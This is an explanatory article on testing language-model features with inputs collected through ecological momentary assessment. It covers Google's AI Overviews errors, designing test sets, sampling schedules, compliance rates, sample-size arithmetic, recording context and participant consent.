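# Testing language-model features with inputs collected in daily life: ecological momentary assessment and what it finds that designed test sets miss

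## Designed test sets and inputs from daily life

Companies build features on large language models, which are AI systems that can answer questions, summarise documents or describe pictures. Each feature has a fixed purpose, such as drafting replies to email or suggesting recipes from a photo of the fridge. Before release, developers usually try a feature on a designed test set, made up of inputs that they or their hired writers invented or picked in advance. Inputs can also come from ecological momentary assessment (EMA), a method from psychology in which people report what they are doing while they do it, in their ordinary surroundings and usually on their own phones. If the report includes whatever the person wanted to give the feature at that moment, developers can test the feature on that input.

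### What Google's testing missed

In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. The feature shows a language model's answer to the query, a few sentences long, above the search results. Within weeks users were sharing screenshots, some of them fake, of absurd answers. Google gave its account of what went wrong in *AI Overviews*, a blog post of 30 May, which SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) attributes to Liz Reid, the head of Google Search.

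By that account, Google had tested the feature extensively, with red-teaming (people deliberately trying to make the system fail), evaluations on samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of live search traffic. According to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*, users could opt in from May 2023, and Google began showing the feature to a subset of ordinary searchers in March 2024. The errors got through even though Google had inputs from real use.

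One of them answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked Google that before the screenshots spread, and few web pages discuss it seriously. The feature builds its answers from top search results, and it linked to a satirical piece on the subject that a geological software firm had republished on its website. Another answer, taken from a discussion forum, recommended glue for making cheese stick to pizza.

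These errors seem to have been missed for different reasons. A sample of typical queries won't contain a question that nobody asks, and an EMA study would almost certainly have missed the question about rocks too. But cheese sliding off a pizza is the kind of problem people look up on their phones while cooking, so an EMA study might have caught that one. Google did not say what the user had typed, or how many outputs from the live trials anybody read. Such a question may never have come up in the trials, or it may have come up without anyone reading the answer.

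Google's repairs covered whole groups of queries. For example, Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions and limited the use of satire and forum posts. Each such group is an input type, a set of inputs that make the same demand on the feature.

### How developers build a test set

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual routine. The developer writes a test case, which consists of an input and a criterion for judging the output. The developer then runs the feature on the input, preferably several times because a model's outputs vary, and code, another model or a person grades each result. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team with a released product can find in its bug tracker and support queue. A team that hasn't released anything has to start with the checks its developers already do by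 hand.

Anthropic also advises developers, in its documentation, to write tests that mirror the real-world distribution of tasks, including edge cases. This is sensible advice, but it is nearly impossible to follow before release because that distribution does not yet exist.

Interviews with practitioners support this. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", which means trying the system informally to see how it feels. Thirteen had trouble settling on a way to evaluate, and the difficulties included imagining what users would ask and testing only the "happy path", where everything goes to plan. In older machine learning, a team could hold back part of its training data as a test set. These teams mostly use someone else's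 model, so they have no such data and must invent test inputs. The interviews mainly cover teams without dedicated testing infrastructure, so they are weaker evidence about a company like Google.

A designed test set covers only the situations its writer thinks of. Someone who writes a thousand cases for a recipe feature will vary the vegetables, but may never think of a photo taken in a dark kitchen with a thumb over the lens. From another thousand cases, the developer will learn more about how the feature handles vegetables, but nothing about how it handles that kind of photo unless the writer happens to think of it.

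Adding more writers also doesn't help much if they all work in the same artificial situation. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) discusses this problem in terms of ecological validity, which is what psychologists call the degree to which findings carry over to naturally occurring situations. One of its examples compares two datasets of questions about photographs. The first, VQA, was created partly with the needs of visually impaired people in mind, but its more than 750,000 questions came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a "smart robot". The second, VizWiz, gathered questions from blind people about photos they had taken on their own phones. These questions nearly always began with "what", and they were often conversational and sometimes incomplete. Answering 21% of them required reading text in the picture,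 and many had no answer because the photo was too poor or showed the wrong thing.

The VizWiz questions are field inputs, meaning inputs that arose while a person was in the setting the feature is intended for. Models of the time did poorly on them, especially when they had to read text. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the mismatch between the two sets of questions doesn't depend on any model.

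de Vries and colleagues found four other common departures from real use: synthetic language, artificial tasks, scripts that people had to follow, and interfaces that allow only a single question. Scripts can leak into the wording. In one set of booking dialogues a participant wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would say "Chinese restaurant". Since realistic data is expensive, they recommend spending on realistic test data first and training on cheaper material if necessary. That suits EMA, which is never going to deliver 750,000 questions.

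### Ecological momentary assessment

EMA grew out of the experience sampling method, which the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues developed at the University of Chicago in the 1970s. Participants in the early studies carried a pager or an alarm watch, and when it went off they filled in a short form about what they were doing and feeling. *How Stable, Really?* treats the two names as roughly the same technique, with EMA the newer term and more closely associated with automatic recording than with pencil and paper. *The Healthy Environments and Active Living for Translational Health (HEALTH) Platform* notes that participants could fill in paper forms long after the event, or complete a whole batch near the end of the study to collect the full payment. Smartphones have reduced this problem.

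Clinical psychologists adopted the method because they had been relying on patients to sum up weeks of their lives during an office visit. *Ecological momentary assessment* (2008), a standard review, defines EMA as repeated sampling of people's current behaviour and experience, in real time and in their natural environments. Test inputs collected this way include the bad light and background noise of real settings, and people don't have to reconstruct them from memory. Repeated sampling also captures the same person on an ordinary weekday as well as at a dinner party.

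Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, explain that when people are asked about an experience afterwards and can no longer retrieve its details, they answer from general beliefs about themselves. The length of the period they are asked about also changes what comes to mind. People thought of rare, intense episodes when asked about anger over the past year, and of mundane ones when asked about the past week. Someone asked in an interview how they would use a recipe feature would probably also answer in general terms and leave out details such as the half onion.

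People asked about the present moment may answer about a different period. In a small study by Stone and colleagues, interviewers phoned participants at random times and asked what period they had been thinking of when they answered. With minimal training, 68% said the moment before the call, compared with 98% with more extensive training.

Classic EMA differs greatly from software testing because it collects reports about people. A mood rating is the result of the study, and nobody can go back and compare it with the mood. A tester wants the input itself, meaning everything the feature receives on one occasion, including text, images, speech and any context the software attaches. A developer can store that input and run it again on next year's model, and a photo doesn't fade as a memory does. But the photo doesn't show why the person took it, so the tester has to rely on self-report for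 the reason, with its known problems. Participants sometimes give the answer they think researchers want, as Stone and colleagues point out, and a participant who knows that the study is about testing may well send in a clever question instead of a real one.

### Five sources of inputs

EMA is one of several ways to get test inputs. These methods differ in who picks the input and whether the tester knows what the person was trying to do.

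| Source | Who chooses the input | Does the tester know the person's goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The developer or a hired writer | Yes, but the writer invented it |
| Red teams | Someone trying to make the feature fail | Yes: to produce a failure |
| EMA and diary studies | The participant, in daily life, though researchers set the schedule or the occasion | Yes, if the form asks |
| Donated conversations | A user, who later decides what to hand over | Only if the donor explains it or the text makes it plain |
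| Production logs (a released product's record of inputs and outputs) | Users, with no thought of testing | No, except by guessing from the text |

Graders can misjudge an output if they don't know the user's goal. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which users thought aloud while trying a product. The model would do something only roughly related to the request, and the technical staff would call it a bug, but the user would be delighted because it had done just what they wanted. A grader who saw only the log would very likely have recorded a failure.

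Logs show what people actually do with a product and how often they do it. But they begin only at release, and de Vries and colleagues note that companies rarely publish them, because of customers' privacy and the data's commercial value. Researchers can instead ask users to donate their conversations, but this captures only what users are willing to share, and they presumably leave out embarrassing or boring conversations. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish red-teaming, which identifies failures, from field testing, which determines how far those failures extend in regular use.

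The main advantage of an EMA study over logs is that it can start before release, but participants then need something to send their inputs to. De Vries and colleagues recommend an old solution, the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person behind the scenes plays the part of the unfinished system.

### Whether tests before release can vouch for a feature

In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman doubt that any set of test inputs can show how well a language model will perform in most of its uses. A company that takes a digit reader to a new country can test it on digits collected there. They argue that nobody can do the same for a general summariser, because nobody can describe all the kinds of document people will give it in a way that would let good results on some carry over to the rest. Even a test set that covered every kind of document would not settle how to grade the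 summaries. One reader may want a summary of a patient's history to find chronic conditions, another to spot risks from a new treatment, and a summary that serves one may fail the other.

They conclude that testing before release can reveal problems with a feature, but that a good result is not a reason to trust it. Users therefore have to evaluate outputs as they work, and designers should give them tools for doing so. Spam filters already do this when they mark a message as suspicious and let the reader decide. For a summary, the tool might be a second summary covering what the first left out.

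One objection to task-time checking is that it moves the work onto users. Doshi-Velez and Glassman accept this in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, *Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman* (2024), and add that checking must be easy enough for people to actually do it. Another problem is that when a user spots an error and moves on, the developer has no stored input to run on the next version, and the next user has to find the same error again. A field study that records the input, the goal and the verdict would give the developer a test to reuse.

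The size of the input space is also a weaker argument than it seems, because a tester can estimate a failure rate without covering the whole space, just as a pollster can estimate support without asking every voter. If a tester draws *n* uses independently and at random from real use and finds no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a feature with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing every time. For 300 uses the bound is 1%, however many inputs are possible.

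The calculation does need a random sample of real use and a sound judgement of each output, and Doshi-Velez and Glassman have a point that these are hard to get. There is no real use to sample before release, real use keeps changing afterwards, and judging an output may depend on a goal that only the user knows. They accept that enough testing could justify trust in a narrow, repetitive use, such as summarising clinical notes for one hospital department. Many features with a fixed purpose are probably closer to that than to an open chat window.

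### Three questions about field collection

Suppose that a share *u* of real use falls in input types that the designed test set lacks. The feature fails at rate *a* on the types in the set and at rate *b* on the missing ones. Its failure rate in use is then

(1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*.

With invented numbers: if 10% of use is of missing types, and the feature fails on 2% of the familiar inputs and 30% of the missing ones, it fails 4.8% of the time. The designed set would suggest 2%. Whether field collection corrects that picture comes down to three questions:

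1. Does it find new input types? (Is *u* above zero?) Comparing the two sets of inputs can settle this without running a model.
2. Do those inputs cause failures? (Is *b* high?) A dark photo may be new to the test set and give the model no trouble at all. To find out, someone has to run the feature on it and grade the output, and to show that *b* is higher than *a* they must grade both sets by the same criterion.
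3. Does it estimate how often failures occur? That takes a sample with a known relation to real use, which a pile of interesting inputs is not.

Little direct evidence exists on language-model features. In the closest studies, researchers either watched testers briefly near their offices, as in the work on the prototyping tool MobileMaker, or replayed production logs.

The value of an EMA study depends heavily on how common the failure is. In the invented example, ten photos from dark kitchens would include at least one failure 97% of the time. Google, however, reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, not wrong answers. To confirm a rate that low by random sampling, a tester would need about 21 million queries with no violations, which is more than any panel of volunteers could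 supply.

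## Deciding whom to ask, when and how often

An EMA study needs a schedule that sets when participants report. The schedule affects which inputs the tester gets, because some moments are easier to capture than others. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* distinguishes time-based schedules, which request reports at random times or fixed intervals, from event-based schedules, in which something the participant does triggers a report.

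### Random times, fixed intervals and events

For a random schedule, researchers divide the waking day into windows, and software picks a random moment in each. Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026) did this with 626 people in four European countries in *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*. Their app sent a short survey in each of seven windows between 8 am and 9.45 pm, and participants had 15 minutes to answer. In a test of a recipe feature, researchers would ask participants whether they want help with food right now and, if so, what input they would give the feature.

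Participants can't prepare for a request sent at a random time, and it can reach somebody who has a use for the feature but hasn't thought of opening it. However, random timing catches long activities more often than short ones. If cooking dinner takes 45 minutes and making a sandwich takes three, a request is 15 times as likely to arrive while the person is cooking dinner. Most requests will arrive when the person isn't dealing with food. A tester can get more inputs by asking about the past two hours, but participants then have to rely on memory, and someone who tried five photos in a row may send only the one that worked.

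With fixed intervals, the phone sends requests at the same times every day. Requests at noon and 6 pm over-represent whatever people do at those hours, and adding more days won't capture a midnight snack. Participants also know when a request is coming and may tidy the fridge first. Some people find predictable requests easier to answer. m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, a blog post by the makers of an EMA platform, reports that fixed schedules sometimes raise compliance, but not in every meta-analysis.

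In event-based studies of smoking, participants may fill in a form every time they light a cigarette. In a software test, opening the feature can bring up the form. Every report then comes with an input, including those from quick uses that randomly timed requests to fill in a form tend to miss. But this method never records the occasions when someone didn't think of using the feature or decided it wouldn't work. It also over-represents heavy users and the tasks that people already believe the feature can do.

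If participants have to start the report themselves, they will also forget some events. *Occurrence of and Reasons for "Missing Events" in Mobile Dietary Assessments* covers three studies in which people logged what they ate. Differences between individuals explained at most 38% of the variation in logging, so most of it came from the same person logging on some occasions and not others. Dropping unreliable participants would therefore not solve the problem. Asking participants each evening how many events they failed to report would at least give a rough count of the missing ones.

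For most features, it probably makes sense to trigger a request when someone uses the feature and to send a few more at random times each day. The tester should store the two sets of inputs separately, because they can learn how often people use the feature only from the triggered set and can find needs that never led to use only in the random set.

### Requests triggered by sensors or a model

Software can also prompt a report when it detects a particular situation. Besides random surveys, Bouchan and colleagues sent surveys triggered by data from a Fitbit wristband. Twenty minutes without a step triggered a survey about sitting, and five minutes at 60 to 140 steps a minute triggered one about walking. Participants answered 66.4% of the triggered surveys and 61.4% of the random ones.

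The rule that triggers the surveys biases such a sample. A person strolling at 50 steps a minute triggers no survey, while a cook who stands still at the stove for 20 minutes could get the one about sitting. The wristband also sent its data only about every 15 minutes, so a survey about a walk could arrive up to 17 minutes after the walk ended. A recipe study that waited for the phone to detect a kitchen would similarly miss everyone cooking at a campsite, and the tester couldn't tell from the data that they were missing.

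*Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* (Cook, Walker and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of nine studies, found that people answered slightly more often at home and close to a change of activity. The correlations were weak, at 0.174 and 0.124. A tester who waits for such moments to get more answers will collect inputs from people who have just sat down, but few from people who are busy with their hands, such as those kneading dough.

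King, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-based Context-Aware EMAs*, discuss the same problem in studies of emotion, where a model that sends requests whenever it predicts an answer may keep sampling the moods in which people tend to answer. They combine the predicted chance of an answer with the model's uncertainty about the person's emotion, which favours less familiar moments. They tested this only on existing data from 91 caregivers and 45 healthy participants, so we don't yet know how people would respond to the new schedule.

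In *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model*, Ahmadi, Shi and Banad (2026) built a system that picks both the questions and the delay before the next request, from 30 minutes to 12 hours. They too used previously collected records, and only cases in which the participant had answered the next scheduled request. Their results therefore can't show whether the system would lead people to miss more or fewer requests.

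An easy safeguard is to send some requests, perhaps a fifth, at random times, regardless of sensor readings or the model's output. The tester can then check whether the random requests bring in types of input that the others miss. If the software records the probability *p* that it would send a request at each sampled moment, the tester can also weight each input by 1/*p*, so that an input from a moment with a 10% chance of a request counts ten times. Weighting can't make up for moments that had no chance of a request, and it doesn't correct for people ignoring requests.

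### How many requests people answer

Wrzus and Neubauer's 2022 meta-analysis, which pooled results from 477 articles, found average compliance of 79%. Bouchan and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found 82% across 68 studies of adults, with individual studies ranging from 38% to 98%. The range is more useful than the average for planning a study. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* pooled 23 studies and found 78.55%, but its prediction interval, the range in which a new study of the same kind would probably fall, was 49% to 93%.

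These studies asked about things like health, mood and activity. None asked for an input to a language-model feature. Photographing the contents of a fridge is more work than ticking a box, so testers should probably expect lower figures.

Cook and colleagues analysed nine studies with 454 participants, most aged 50 or over, who answered on a smartwatch or tablet. They responded to 79.95% of about 146,000 requests. The rate was 82.3% in the evening and about 79% earlier in the day. The older participants accounted for this difference, since the younger ones answered about 65% at any time of day. Bouchan and colleagues found the opposite, with 58.1% in the evening and 64.3% in the morning. No single hour seems to be best for everyone, so a team testing a recipe feature should run a pilot to check whether its participants answer at dinner time.

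Cook and colleagues report that response rates were lower for longer forms, with a correlation of −0.433 between the number of questions and the response rate. Each extra question was associated with a response rate about two percentage points lower. This comparison is partly between studies with different participants, so the number of questions may not be the only cause.

Le, Potter and colleagues (2025) went to the other extreme in *Feasibility and Utility of Multimodal Micro Ecological Momentary Assessment on a Smartwatch*. For seven days, 20 people wore a smartwatch that vibrated every five minutes and asked for their posture or activity, which they could enter with a tap or say aloud. They answered 72.4% of the requests, or about 84 a day each. That is a high rate, but a tap took under a second, and most participants were students.

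The 72.4% also covers only the requests that the watch delivered. Participants answered 63.1% of the requests Le and colleagues had scheduled, and flat batteries caused most of the gap. A tester should report both figures, because batteries are more likely to run out late in the day, so more requests will be lost at dinner than at breakfast.

Participants' own reports of compliance can be badly wrong. In *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), Stone and colleagues asked people with chronic pain to make three entries a day at set times for 21 days. One group wrote on paper cards in a binder that recorded when they used it. They handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, but the binder's records showed that their actual compliance was only 11%. On 32% of days they never opened the binder, yet they claimed more than 90% compliance for those days too. A second group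 used an electronic diary that put a time on every entry, and their actual compliance was 94%. The electronic diary also had other features to encourage compliance, so the groups differed in more than the medium. These results are a reason for testers to keep both the time a participant took a photo and the time it arrived.

### Employees, beta users and the public

Compliance rates cover only people who joined the study. Researchers usually know little about those who didn't, but Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding light on participant selection bias in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) studies*, could compare the two groups because everyone they invited already belonged to an American internet panel. Of the 3,014 people invited, all aged 50 or over, 29.1% agreed to take part, or 39.2% excluding those without a suitable phone. Since only about 12% of people invited to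 the panel had joined it, Stone and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the general population would agree to take part. Of the 877 who agreed, 193 never answered a request, so only 23% of the people invited supplied any data.

Those who joined were not typical. Among people who were completely confident about typing on a computer, 46.2% took part, compared with 7.6% of those who were not confident at all. People with high incomes were more than twice as likely to join as people with low incomes, but race and personality made no clear difference. Having few participants who struggle with computers is a problem for testing, because they may well send the inputs that developers are least likely to think of.

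A company's employees are the easiest people to recruit and probably the least useful for finding new inputs. They know roughly what the feature can do and will phrase their requests accordingly, so their inputs may closely resemble the designed test set. Beta users, who volunteer to try unfinished software, at least have their own use for it, but they too are likely to be confident with technology. This is an extrapolation from the panel study, which covered neither group. Employees are still good for a pilot to find out whether the form works.

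To spot recruitment bias, the tester can compare participants with the intended users on age, type of phone and confidence with technology, and check whether the inputs differ along those lines. An imbalance in confidence, for example, matters less if confident and unconfident participants send the same types of input. Otherwise, the study needs more people from the underrepresented group. Quotas help, as does lending equipment, which Bouchan and colleagues did for people without a compatible phone. Weighting is a poor substitute when a group is very small, because if two participants have to stand in for a third of the public, the result depends too much on the inputs those two happened to send.

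### Fatigue and reactivity

People get tired of answering, but the response rate doesn't always fall as a result. Le and colleagues saw it drop by about one percentage point a day, while Bouchan and colleagues saw no clear decline over seven days. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2022), which drew on 488 studies, found lower compliance in studies with more days and more requests in total.

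In Cook and colleagues' analysis the response rate didn't fall over time either, although many fewer participants were left at the end of the longest studies. But the answers got worse. In the second half of a study, people's ratings varied less than in the first half and clustered more around their most common answer. The equivalent in a software test would be shorter messages, the same fridge photo sent repeatedly, or a growing share of reports that there is nothing to send. Testers should plot these by day of participation, along with the response rate.

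Reminders can reduce the number of missed requests. Srinivas, Bodke and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent 12 requests a day for four weeks and got answers to half of them. In a second trial with 38 other participants, those who got repeated sound alerts answered 60% of requests, compared with 40% for those who did not. More alerts won't improve the answers themselves. In Le and colleagues' interviews, 11 of the 20 participants named repeating the same label as the main burden, and some admitted to tapping whatever was closest when in a hurry. Shorter forms and shorter participation are better ways to reduce the burden and the hurried answers.

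Participants will soon learn to choose "nothing to send" if it ends the form and a real input leads to six more questions, so both routes should take about the same time. m-Path reports about 7% higher compliance in studies that pay, but a tester should pay participants for responding, whether or not they send an input, or they will make some inputs up.

Reactivity is the effect of the requests on what people do. Someone whose phone mentions recipes three times a day may open the feature more often, or cook something that looks better in a photo. The studies above offer little evidence on the size of this effect. Some of Le and colleagues' participants said they instinctively looked at the watch when it vibrated, which shows that requests attract attention but not that they changed what anyone did.

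Signs of reactivity include a burst of use just after requests and a change in the mix of inputs over the first few days. Fatigue or a public holiday can also change the mix. Starting participants on different dates separates the effect of a holiday from that of time in the study. To isolate reactivity, the tester can randomly assign some participants to receive one request a day and others six, then compare how often the app itself records them opening the feature. If the group with six requests opens it more, the requests are creating use. The tester should then send fewer requests and can also discard the first days, as Bouchan and colleagues did with the day of the introductory visit and the day after.

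### How large a sample the study yields

Suppose a team recruits 40 people for 14 days and sends three requests a day. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- The team sends 40 × 14 × 3 = 1,680 requests.
- Participants answer 75% of them, which gives 1,260 answers.
- Of those answers, 40% contain a usable input, which gives 504 inputs, or 12.6 per person.

The 40% is the least certain figure. It would be optimistic for a feature that people want once a day, unless each form covers several hours.

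The 504 inputs are worth less than 504 independent ones, because one person's inputs resemble each other. The same cook photographs the same fridge under the same bad lamp, and if the feature fails on one of those photos it will probably fail on others. The within-person correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance in whatever the tester is counting, such as failures. It is 0 if two inputs from one person are no more alike than inputs from two strangers, and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* inputs per person, the variance of an estimated failure rate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

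design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11.6 × 0.1 = 2.16. The effective sample is then 504/2.16, or about 233, so the study estimates a failure rate about as precisely as it would with one input from each of 233 people. If the feature passed on every input, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be roughly 3/233, or 1.3%, instead of the 0.6% that 504 independent inputs would give. The number of input types the 504 cover has to be calculated separately.

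The table shows what happens if the team changes the plan and everything else stays the same.

| People | Days | Inputs | Inputs per person | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 504 | 12.6 | 2.16 | 233 |
| 80 | 7 | 504 | 6.3 | 1.53 | 329 |
| 40 | 28 | 1,008 | 25.2 | 3.42 | 295 |
| 80 | 14 | 1,008 | 12.6 | 2.16 | 467 |

Doubling the number of people doubles the effective sample, while doubling the number of days raises it by about a quarter. Studying 80 people for one week gives a larger effective sample than studying 40 people for four weeks, with half as many requests. However long the study runs, the effective sample can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ, which is 400 for 40 people. Longer studies do worse than the table suggests because compliance tends to fall over time.

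More days can still be the better choice if people are expensive to recruit. If adding a person costs *k* times as much as getting one more input from someone already in the study, precision for a given budget is highest at √(*k*(1 − ρ)/ρ) inputs per person. With ρ at 0.1 and *k* at 16, that is 12 inputs, close to the original plan. A longer study is also more likely to capture less common situations, such as a dinner party or a week with a broken oven.

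These estimates depend on ρ, which the team would have to estimate from a pilot. Bouchan and colleagues attribute 18.4% of the variance in answering to differences between individuals, and the food-logging studies put the figure for logging at up to 38%. Those figures describe whether people respond, not whether a feature fails on what they send, but they suggest that 0.1 may be too low. At 0.184, the original plan's effective sample would drop to 161, and at 0.38 to 93. The formula also assumes that everyone contributes equally, so a few enthusiasts who send 60 photos each would reduce the effective sample further. It doesn't account for bias either. If people never answer while their hands are covered in dough, recruiting another 400 of them won't produce photos from those moments.

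## Recording an input with its context on the person's own device

Once a participant has an input to send, the software has to store eight fields so that a developer can run the feature on that input months later and judge the result.

| Field | Example from a recipe feature | What the tester can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The original photo and the typed words | Run the feature again |
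| What the software attached | Saved allergies, earlier messages | Tell a bad photo from an out-of-date allergy setting |
| Setting | Home kitchen, 7.10 pm, poor light | Find out which surroundings go with failures |
| Goal | "Use up the spinach" | Judge whether a sensible-looking recipe was any use |
| Expected output | "Something quick with eggs" | Separate what the person wanted from what they settled for |
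| Actual output | The recipe on the screen | Confirm that the feature failed on that occasion |
| Judgement, with its time | "No good, I don't have an oven" | Check the grader's verdict against the user's |
| Versions | Model, prompt and settings | Trace a changed result to a changed model or prompt |

The device should save each input as the original file. Compressing a photo may remove the grain that confused the model, and a transcript of a spoken request leaves out background noise such as an extractor fan.

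The context attached to an input is easy to forget because users rarely see it. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect on a task that depends on it heavily. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had to predict what a phone's owner was about to do from the time, the type of place, a short personal profile and the owner's recent intentions. It was right in 7.2% of 1,000 cases with all of this context, 4.1% without the time, 6.1% without the place and 6.5% without the profile. The drops for place and profile were only 11 and 7 cases, which could be chance. But a tester who lost the time stamps would see failures that users of such a feature never had.

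Participants should state the output they expect before they see the model's, because a fluent answer may change what they think they wanted. A good time to ask is the few seconds while the model is working, because asking before they submit the input might lead them to write a clearer request than usual. Ordinary bug reports have less need of a field for expected output, because a reader can infer that an app shouldn't crash but not what someone wanted for dinner. In *FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, 2026), two experts gave every bug report they rated full marks for expected behaviour because they could easily infer it.

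The record should include the time of the judgement because people change their minds. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 71 chatbot conversations that users rated immediately and again an average of about 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. This is weak evidence about how often people revise their judgements, because only eight people took part and trust was the only one of five ratings to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Participants described experiences that might lead someone to revise a rating. One confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it no longer applied. Another cooked from a chatbot's recipe, needed help from YouTube to follow it and found the meal disappointing. A recipe study should therefore ask for a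 judgement after the meal as well as when the person gets the recipe.

Software has to record the versions because users won't report them. None of the feature requests that Ebrahimi Pourasad and colleagues collected through a plain text box gave the app's version, while their tool recorded it every time.

### Tools that wait for the user

Yang and colleagues built the FingerTip 20K dataset using a method close to event-based EMA. For a month, 95 people in mainland China collected records on their own Android phones. When they wanted to do something on the phone, they could open the researchers' app, write their intention in one sentence and choose one of 12 types of place or add their own. They then carried out the task in the usual app while the software recorded screenshots, taps and typing. The app could remind them to make a record when they woke the screen, and it accepted up to 12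 records a day. Participants supplied 21,437 records, roughly seven a day each.

The demonstration is a strong form of expected output because people show what they wanted done instead of describing it. A feature that books tickets could collect demonstrations, but a recipe feature can't. The daily cap keeps a few enthusiasts from dominating the data, though it also omits some inputs from their busiest days.

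Yang and colleagues prepared the data in ways that make it less useful for finding failures. They encouraged participants to avoid ambiguous wording, and they deleted records they considered low-quality, although they kept typos and accidental taps. A tester would want the ambiguous requests too, because people will send them to the released feature.

FeedAIde requires less writing. When a user shakes the phone, the tool captures a screenshot, device details and a log of recent actions, and GPT-4.1 suggests up to three things the user may want to report. The user picks one or writes something else, then answers two follow-up questions, and the model writes the report. Ebrahimi Pourasad and colleagues tried it with seven employees of a gym, who recreated two bugs and two feature requests with both FeedAIde and the text box in the gym's existing app. This produced 27 reports from each tool.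 Experts scored the bug reports from 0 to 2 on steps to reproduce the problem. Reports from the text box averaged 0.14, and those from FeedAIde averaged 2.00.

The log of actions explains that perfect score. The test is weak evidence about use in daily life, because the researchers scripted the scenarios and one of the two experts was an author of the paper. It does show that software can supply details that users leave out. Finding out people's goals was harder. Only 53.8% of FeedAIde's feature requests described the underlying problem, though none from the text box did, and the experts noticed that the follow-up questions often refined the user's proposed solution instead.

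FeedAIde's opening suggestions matched what the user had in mind about 30% of the time. A user in a hurry may tap a suggestion that is nearly right, and the record then contains the model's version of their goal. It would be safer to ask first for a sentence in the user's own words.

### Tools that record in the background

For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers' computer use over a month. Their software took a screenshot every second and logged the names of apps and windows. From more than 500 hours they extracted 28,528 events, of which 7,222 involved a language model. The screenshots show what the person was doing before turning to the model, which few people would think to write down. Tang and colleagues inferred the volunteers' purposes afterwards, without asking them, and sorted the events into categories such as information lookup. They also dropped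 events shorter than three seconds, which could exclude cases where a user glanced at a bad answer and closed the window.

*Contextualizing Smartphone-Typed Language With User Input Intention* (Bemmann, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to infer the purpose of typed text from the placeholder, the hint in an empty text box such as "Type a message". The researchers' Android module ran for three to six months on the phones of 624 people in Germany. It counted words by dictionary category on the phone, and no raw text left the device. A placeholder was available for 59.5% of inputs, and the researchers could assign a purpose to 52.63% of all inputs. Of these, 44.0% were messages and 33.8% were searches. Searches averaged 2.3 words and messages 12.4 words.

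A tester could use such figures to check whether the requests in a designed test set are realistic in length, but couldn't run a feature on any of the inputs. The placeholder also shows only what the text box is for. Someone who types "spinach" into a search box may want a recipe or to know whether the spinach has spoiled.

Background recording captures uses that people forget or find too boring to report, but it is far more intrusive, and the tester has to guess what people were trying to do. When people choose what to record, they can explain it, but the tester sees only what they thought worth recording. This also applies to the test cases that testers save in MobileMaker.

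BITE, a browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built, combines the two approaches. It detects chatbot conversations on nine topics, such as travel and restaurants, and prompts the user to rate them. It also keeps a list of visited sites, page titles and times on the user's computer. If the user later opens an email that shares enough vocabulary with the conversation, BITE prompts them for a second rating and for permission to share the browsing history between the two moments. In two weeks it captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. It missed chatbot use on phones, and it doesn't prompt for a second rating when the user's action produces no email.

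In a recipe study, the phone could similarly keep a record of every use for a few days, with the attached context and the versions. The participant would add their goal and judgement, then decide what to send. The tester would see only the inputs that participants agree to share, but the phone could count the ones they withhold.

### Consent, bystanders and deletion

At enrolment, participants can't know what their future inputs will contain. The software should therefore ask for consent again at each submission and show everything that is about to leave the phone, including context the participant may not know about. BITE asks for permission each time before collecting browsing history, but three of its eight users wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* describes a more detailed consent form. After trying a chatbot about Swiss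 ballot initiatives, some participants in this 2026 study could choose which data to donate, for what purpose, where researchers could store it and for how long. Filling in such a form six times a day would drive people away, so an EMA study could save their choices as defaults and ask only for confirmation.

Participants can't consent for other people. A photo of the fridge may include a child or a school letter on the door, which the tester can blur because a recipe feature doesn't need them. Email is harder because a feature that drafts replies needs the original sender's words. The tester can ask the sender for permission, replace the message with an invented one that makes the same demand, or run the test on the phone and collect only the result.

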